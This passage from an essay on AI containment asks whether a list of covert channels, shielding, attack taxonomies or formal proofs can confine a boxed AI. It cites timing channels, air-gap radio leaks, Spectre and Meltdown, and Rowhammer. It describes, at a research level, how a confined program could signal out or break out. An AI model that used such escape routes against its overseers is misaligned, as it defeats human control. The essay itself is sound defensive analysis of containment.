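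No published experiment seems to test these predictions on containment, though one would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could show some engineers one channel, others several, others several with the principle, and the rest none, then give them all the same description of an isolated computer. Each engineer would list the ways out and estimate how many published channels the list had missed, and the researchers could count the actual number. If engineers shown one example missed more channels than those shown none but thought they had missed fewer, Yudkowsky would have had a good reason for his secrecy. If the examples made their estimates more accurate, the people who wanted the transcripts published would have the better case, even for readers who never guard a machine.

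## Whether a list of channels can become a general defence

Some people draw a general rule from a single example. On Multicians, a website about the early multi-user operating system Multics, Van Vleck recalls telling his colleague Bob Mullen in about 1976 that programs could not usefully signal to each other through timing, because the signals would be too slow and noisy. A few days later, Mullen showed him two running programs. Text typed into one came out of the other a few seconds later, with an occasional X in place of a letter. The first program either read certain pages of a public file or left them alone. The second read the same pages and timed how long that took, since a page already in memory arrived sooner.

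Van Vleck concluded that any resource two programs share dynamically is a channel, not just public files, because if one program's wait depends on what the other does, the first program can observe that wait. Mullen had helped by pointing out that demand for the processor or the disk would work about as well.

A rule like this is more useful than a new checklist item, and engineers can act on it more easily than on a warning that all lists are incomplete. It can lead to a general defence, which blocks a whole class of channels, including ones nobody has listed. Engineers have looked for such defences by listing what programs share, blocking forms of energy, classifying known attacks and proving theorems about machines.

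### Listing everything two programs share

Kemmerer (1983), in *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology*, turned the first of these ideas into a procedure. The analyst writes down every resource that more than one program can change or observe, and splits it into attributes, since one program may see only the size of a file and another only whether it is locked. Each attribute gets a row in a table, and each operation that programs can perform gets a column. The analyst then writes R where an operation reads an attribute and M where it modifies one. This is a small part of his example, a system of shared files:

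| Attribute | Lock a file | Open a file | Ask whether a file is locked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the file is locked | R, M | R | R |
| Which programs have it open | R | R, M | |

The first row contains a possible channel, because one program can lock a file or leave it unlocked and another can check whether it is locked. Lampson needed a colleague to point out that file locks could leak information, whereas here an analyst finds the leak by filling in the table.

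The table must also include indirect effects. Suppose the login operation reads the password file and then updates a list of active users. A program that reads only the list might still learn something about a password, so the analyst adds an R for the password file to that program's column. The analyst repeats this process until no new entries appear.

A row with both letters is a working channel only if the sender can force the change, the receiver can detect it, and the two can start together and keep their signals in order. For a timing channel, both also need a clock. Kemmerer wrote that finding a scenario for the last step takes "imagination and insight", so the procedure reduces the need for inspiration but doesn't remove it.

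The analyst then measures how many bits per second the channel can carry and decides whether to block it, add noise or ignore it. American government criteria of the 1980s classed rates above 100 bits per second as high, because many computer terminals ran at about that speed. Channels below one bit per second were acceptable in most settings. By that standard, Guri's heat channel would have been acceptable and his radio signal from the memory bus would have been borderline.

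Blocking a channel usually means that programs stop sharing something. In *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, a manual for the US National Computer Security Center, Gligor (1993) describes a channel in which programs request and release memory from a common pool. Giving each security level its own part of the pool removes the channel and any variation that depends on the pool. But this wastes resources. Van Vleck noted that to close the channel through processor demand, the system would have to reserve time for each level and leave the processor idle whenever a level didn't use its share.

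Gligor described the purpose of such analysis as discovering "(hopefully all)" illicit ways to get information out. Kemmerer also promised more assurance but no guarantee. He warned that an analyst working from an English description can't find every channel and should repeat the work on the program code. He also assumed a computer with a single processor that runs one program at a time, and few computers work that way now.

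The rows are the weak point because they come from a description of the system. An analyst in 2010 working from the best available code would have had a row for the contents of each memory location, but no row for the charge in a cell and no M to show that opening one row of memory cells disturbs the next, since the code doesn't mention either.

### Blocking a form of energy

A metal enclosure weakens radio waves regardless of which part of the computer produced them, so the people who install it don't need to know that a memory bus can transmit.

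Claude Shannon's theory of communication explains why this works against signals nobody has thought of. For a channel with a limited range of frequencies and ordinary random noise, the most information that any code can carry reliably is

C = B × log₂(1 + S ÷ N)

C is the rate in bits per second, B is the width of the frequency range in hertz, and S and N are the power of the signal and the noise at the receiver. Suppose, with invented numbers, that somebody outside listens across 20 million hertz to a signal a million times weaker than the noise. Then C is about 29 bits per second, and a 4,096-bit key could get out in under three minutes. An enclosure that weakened the signal a thousandfold would lower the limit to 0.029 bits per second, and the key would take at least 39 hours. One that weakened it a millionfold would raise the minimum to about four and a half years.

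A cleverer program can get closer to the limit but can't exceed it, which is a much firmer claim than anyone can make about a list of known transmitters. Lampson was right that any nonzero effect can carry a message, but a shield slows the message by an amount the builder can choose.

Guri suggested shielding, jamming and distance as remedies for his AIR-FI signal, according to EEJournal's *Hacking a Secure Air-Gapped Computer*. Jamming raises the noise, N, while shielding and distance lower the signal power, S. In open space, the power of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance. A signal that is just readable at seven metres is about 76 times weaker at 61 metres, the edge of the 200-foot zone that American cipher centres had to control in the 1950s. But van Eck expected better equipment to extend his range from 50 metres to a kilometre, where the signal would be 400 times weaker.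 Relying on distance or shielding therefore means guessing how good the attacker's equipment is, though a good shield leaves more room for error.

A builder must also repeat the exercise for every form of energy. A thin metal screen that stops radio may do little about sound, and neither soundproofing nor a radio shield stops signals on the power cable. Heat is the hardest to contain, as Bell found with its modified cipher machine, because all the power a computer uses eventually becomes heat that has to leave the machine. The builder can still hide the pattern in the heat by running pointless calculations so that the machine always draws the same power, much as Lampson proposed for the visible load on a shared computer.

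The enclosure also needs openings, at least for power, cooling and the permitted channel, and somebody has to go in to do repairs. An employee's smartwatch can carry data out through the door. So this defence protects very well against unknown transmitters, provided their signals have to pass through the wall.

### A tree with empty branches

Shields don't stop one program from spying on another inside the same processor. Most of the processor attacks published since 2018 exploit transient execution. When a program reaches a test, such as whether a number is within an allowed range, the processor predicts the result and runs the next instructions early. If the prediction was wrong, the processor discards that work, and in the digital model nothing happened. But the data it fetched may still be in the cache, a small store of recently used data, and a program can detect this by timing its own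 requests for data.

*Survey of Transient Execution Attacks* (Xiong, 2020) dates the first disclosures, Spectre and Meltdown, to January 2018. Others followed so quickly that researchers lost track, and at least one attack got a name that put it in the wrong family.

*A Systematic Evaluation of Transient Execution Attacks and Defenses* (Canella, Van Bulck and colleagues, 2018) sorts the attacks into a tree by cause. The first fork separates attacks that exploit the processor's wrong guesses, such as Spectre, from those that exploit faults, such as Meltdown. In a Meltdown attack, a program tries to access forbidden data, and the processor briefly continues working with that data before it reports the fault.

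They divided the Spectre attacks by which of four components mispredicted. Three of these learn from past behaviour, so an attacker can train them to guess wrongly. The training can happen in the victim's program or in another program. It can use either the instruction the attacker wants mispredicted or another whose address looks the same to the predictor. Together, these choices give four training strategies. They divided the Meltdown attacks by type of fault and then, for one type, by which memory permission the attack bypassed.

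Once the researchers had drawn the branches of the tree, they could see which ones nobody had tried, and they tested those on real processors. They found six attacks that earlier work had missed. Four were new combinations of a Spectre predictor and a training strategy. Three of these involved the component that guesses whether a program will take a branch, and one the component that guesses where a jump will go. The other two were Meltdown attacks. One got around protection keys, which a program can use to restrict access to parts of its own memory, and the other got around an instruction that checks whether a position lies within a list. The second also worked on AMD processors, which people had assumed were immune to anything like Meltdown.

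Six more Meltdown branches produced no leak. After a division by zero, for instance, the processor carried on with a zero in place of the result, so no data leaked. Two successes out of eight is still a respectable result for guesses made from a diagram. Canella and colleagues suggested that only faults, and not the other kinds of exception a processor can raise, allow Meltdown attacks, though they added that their experiments might have failed.

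The tree also showed why so many defences were too narrow. Several hid only the traces in the cache, but a program can leave traces elsewhere, for example by keeping part of the processor busy. Canella and colleagues found that most defences, including some already in use, did not stop every variant. They thought a processor could block Meltdown at its cause by substituting a dummy value for the forbidden data. That is a general defence if the processor does it in every case. But *Store-to-Leak Forwarding* (2019) soon reported leaks from processors that were supposed to resist Meltdown, and Canella and colleagues have since published a larger tree.

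A classification mostly predicts new combinations of things it already contains, which are grade 1 surprises. Nobody could have drawn this tree in 2017, when none of the attacks on it had been published, and studying its branches would not suggest a radio signal. Xiong also used a classification to judge which untried attacks were feasible, but those attacks were of the same general kind as the ones already classified.

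Recognising a class of vulnerability doesn't remove existing examples from software either. Canella and colleagues report that in April 2018 an automated tool flagged 736 places in the Linux kernel that might be open to one kind of Spectre attack. Developers had protected about 15 places by then. Many of the flagged places were false alarms, but somebody had to check them. The number of protected places was still rising a year later.

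### Proofs and the models behind them

A proof can cover every case, including cases nobody has imagined. Omohundro, a computer scientist who argues for using proofs to secure machines, gives the example of a weight on a spring. A simulation predicts the weight's position only for as long as it runs, but if the total energy is known, a proof that it stays constant gives a limit on how far the weight can ever move, whatever its starting position.

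*SoK* (2021), which takes its names for Spectre attacks from Canella's tree, examines tools that apply similar reasoning to software. One of them, Spectector, compares the memory a program would access if the processor always guessed correctly with what it might access after a wrong guess. If the two differ, the program may leak. Canella and colleagues note that the method is too slow for large programs and covers only one branch of the tree. Even a perfect result would therefore not rule out leaks through the other predictors.

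In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that advanced AI will soon make it practical to build machines that provably meet human requirements, and that nothing else can guarantee control of artificial general intelligence. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by a larger group, includes the main qualification to such proofs in its definition. A verifier certifies that a system meets its specification "relative to the world model", a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings.

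Isolated systems can defeat such a certificate in two ways. Rowhammer violates the assumption that memory changes only when something writes to it. A radio leak can expose a secret without violating any assumption. A theorem that a program never writes a secret to an output file remains true even while the memory bus broadcasts that secret to the next room, because the theorem doesn't cover radio emissions.

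For the first kind of failure, the list of assumptions is complete in a way that a list of channels never is. If a theorem shows that certain assumptions guarantee confinement, then every escape, as the theorem defines it, must violate at least one of them. A designer can ask specialists whether each assumption holds. For example, a memory engineer in 2012 might well have said no if asked whether memory changes only when something writes to it.

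Proofs can't repair the second kind of failure unless somebody adds the missing effects to the model. Omohundro accepts this. He and Goldhaber set out their programme in *Provably Safe AI* (2024), and he used Rowhammer as his example in the online discussion that followed. He described engineering as a stack of models, each of which depends on the one below. Digital circuits depend on the chip's physical layout, which depends on how electric fields and materials behave. Chips normally keep these layers apart, but an adversary who can reach a lower layer can break guarantees made about a higher one.

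His ideal solution is a chip whose behaviour provably matches the digital model. For the faulty memory already in use, he proposed that engineers write a formal model of the chip's electrical physics and use it to work out every access pattern that can flip a bit. AI systems would then rewrite programs so that they provably never produce those patterns. He doubted that any other technique could work.

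This would need much less than a perfect description of every electron, because a proof can use bounds. It might be enough to know that no cell flips before a neighbouring row has been opened 10,000 times. If the chip refreshes its rows every 64 milliseconds, a program could then open the same row at most once every 6.4 microseconds on average. Kim and colleagues' tests opened a row every 55 nanoseconds, over a hundred times as often. Counting both neighbouring rows would tighten the limit. Programs rewritten to stay within it would presumably run more slowly whenever they needed the same row repeatedly.

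But the figure of 10,000 has to come from tests on a sample of chips, and tests can't show that a chip is safe. The most important number in an otherwise exact proof would therefore be an estimate. A critic in the same discussion made this objection to physical guarantees in general, saying that engineers' figures for drones and bridges are always estimates.

Omohundro replied that where certainty is impossible, a proof can still put a limit on the probability of failure. He added that ordinary probability is good enough only for random events that an adversary can't influence, such as most stray particles that hit a chip. Manufacturers had treated wrong bits as rare accidents, and their estimates may have been sound until Rowhammer allowed a program to cause the errors on purpose.

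The post *Side-channels* proposes treating leaks into a system differently from leaks out of it, on the grounds that a program which correctly computes a fixed function can learn only from its inputs.

### The rules applied to the three cases

The table asks what each rule would have done if somebody had applied it before the discovery, without knowing about the case.

| Rule | Evolved circuits | Leaks across an air gap | Rowhammer |
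|---|---|---|---|
| List shared resources | Only if the list included the mains supply and the surrounding air | No, because the receiver is outside the system described | Only if programs could not share a memory chip |
| Shield, filter and separate | Radio and mains disturbances, but not effects inside Thompson's chip | Yes, for each form of energy that has to cross the barrier | Only if each program had its own memory chip |
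| Classify known cases | Partly | Partly, since sound from one component suggests sound from others | Partly, since disturbance in flash memory suggests the same in main memory |
| Prove, using the digital model | No | No | No |
| Prove, using a physical model | Doubtful | Only if the requirements limit emissions | Yes, if the model is accurate |

Shielding works best when a signal has to cross a wall. It would have stopped the evolved radio from picking up signals from the PCs in Layzell's laboratory, and better filters on the mains might have kept the soldering iron from disrupting the oscillators.

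There is some historical support for listing Rowhammer under classification. When Mutlu's group moved from flash memory to main memory, they were in effect filling in an empty category, even though they had not written out a classification.

The evolved circuits would have been hard to capture in a physical model, because Layzell's oscillators depended on small differences between supposedly identical transistors. A proof with bounds wide enough to include every such transistor might have been correct but too loose to predict much about what the circuit would do.

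Several of the conditional entries look better than they should, because anyone who fills in the table today knows the answers. A careful analyst in 1995 might have listed the mains supply as a shared resource, but is less likely to have written "Programs must not share a memory chip". Van Vleck's rule, followed strictly, would have led to that entry, since programs do share memory chips. However, the same reasoning would also forbid them to share a processor, a disk or a power supply. The result would be a stricter form of total isolation, which Lampson dismissed as impractical.

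Dedicated hardware is less impractical for one valuable program than for a thousand ordinary ones. A builder could give a boxed AI its own computer, so that a Rowhammer attack could not reach another program's data. The supervisor would also have to run on a different machine, which rules out an ordinary sandbox.

### What the rules leave open

Anyone can name permitted channels as a class, but they remain open under every rule. Kemmerer excluded them from his method and left them to the rules about who may read what.

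Another class consists of physical effects between parts that have to stay close together. It includes the cells in Thompson's chip that affected the output without a connected path, and memory rows that disturb their neighbours and are too close together to wall off. Builders can shrink this class by putting fewer programs on each machine, using simpler hardware and leaving wider margins, but they can't eliminate it, because every chip has parts that sit close together. Naming the class still helps them decide where to spend money on testing.

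Omohundro thinks the remaining effects, those outside known physics, hardly matter for such devices. Following the physicist Sean Carroll, he argues that known laws describe everything that happens at energies below 10¹¹ electron volts and away from extreme gravity. Chemical bonds involve less than ten electron volts, so a program would need something like a particle accelerator to exceed that range. He still expects a superintelligent adversary to look for gaps, and wants systems that can detect attempts to push them outside the conditions their models cover.

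If he is right, almost every remaining route uses familiar physics in a part of the machine that the description left out. If Yudkowsky is right to doubt that ours is the first generation to know the true laws, there may also be routes that use physics we don't know, and nobody can describe them more specifically than that. Engineers can't test a wall against such routes, and Shannon's formula doesn't help, because nobody would know what value to enter for S.
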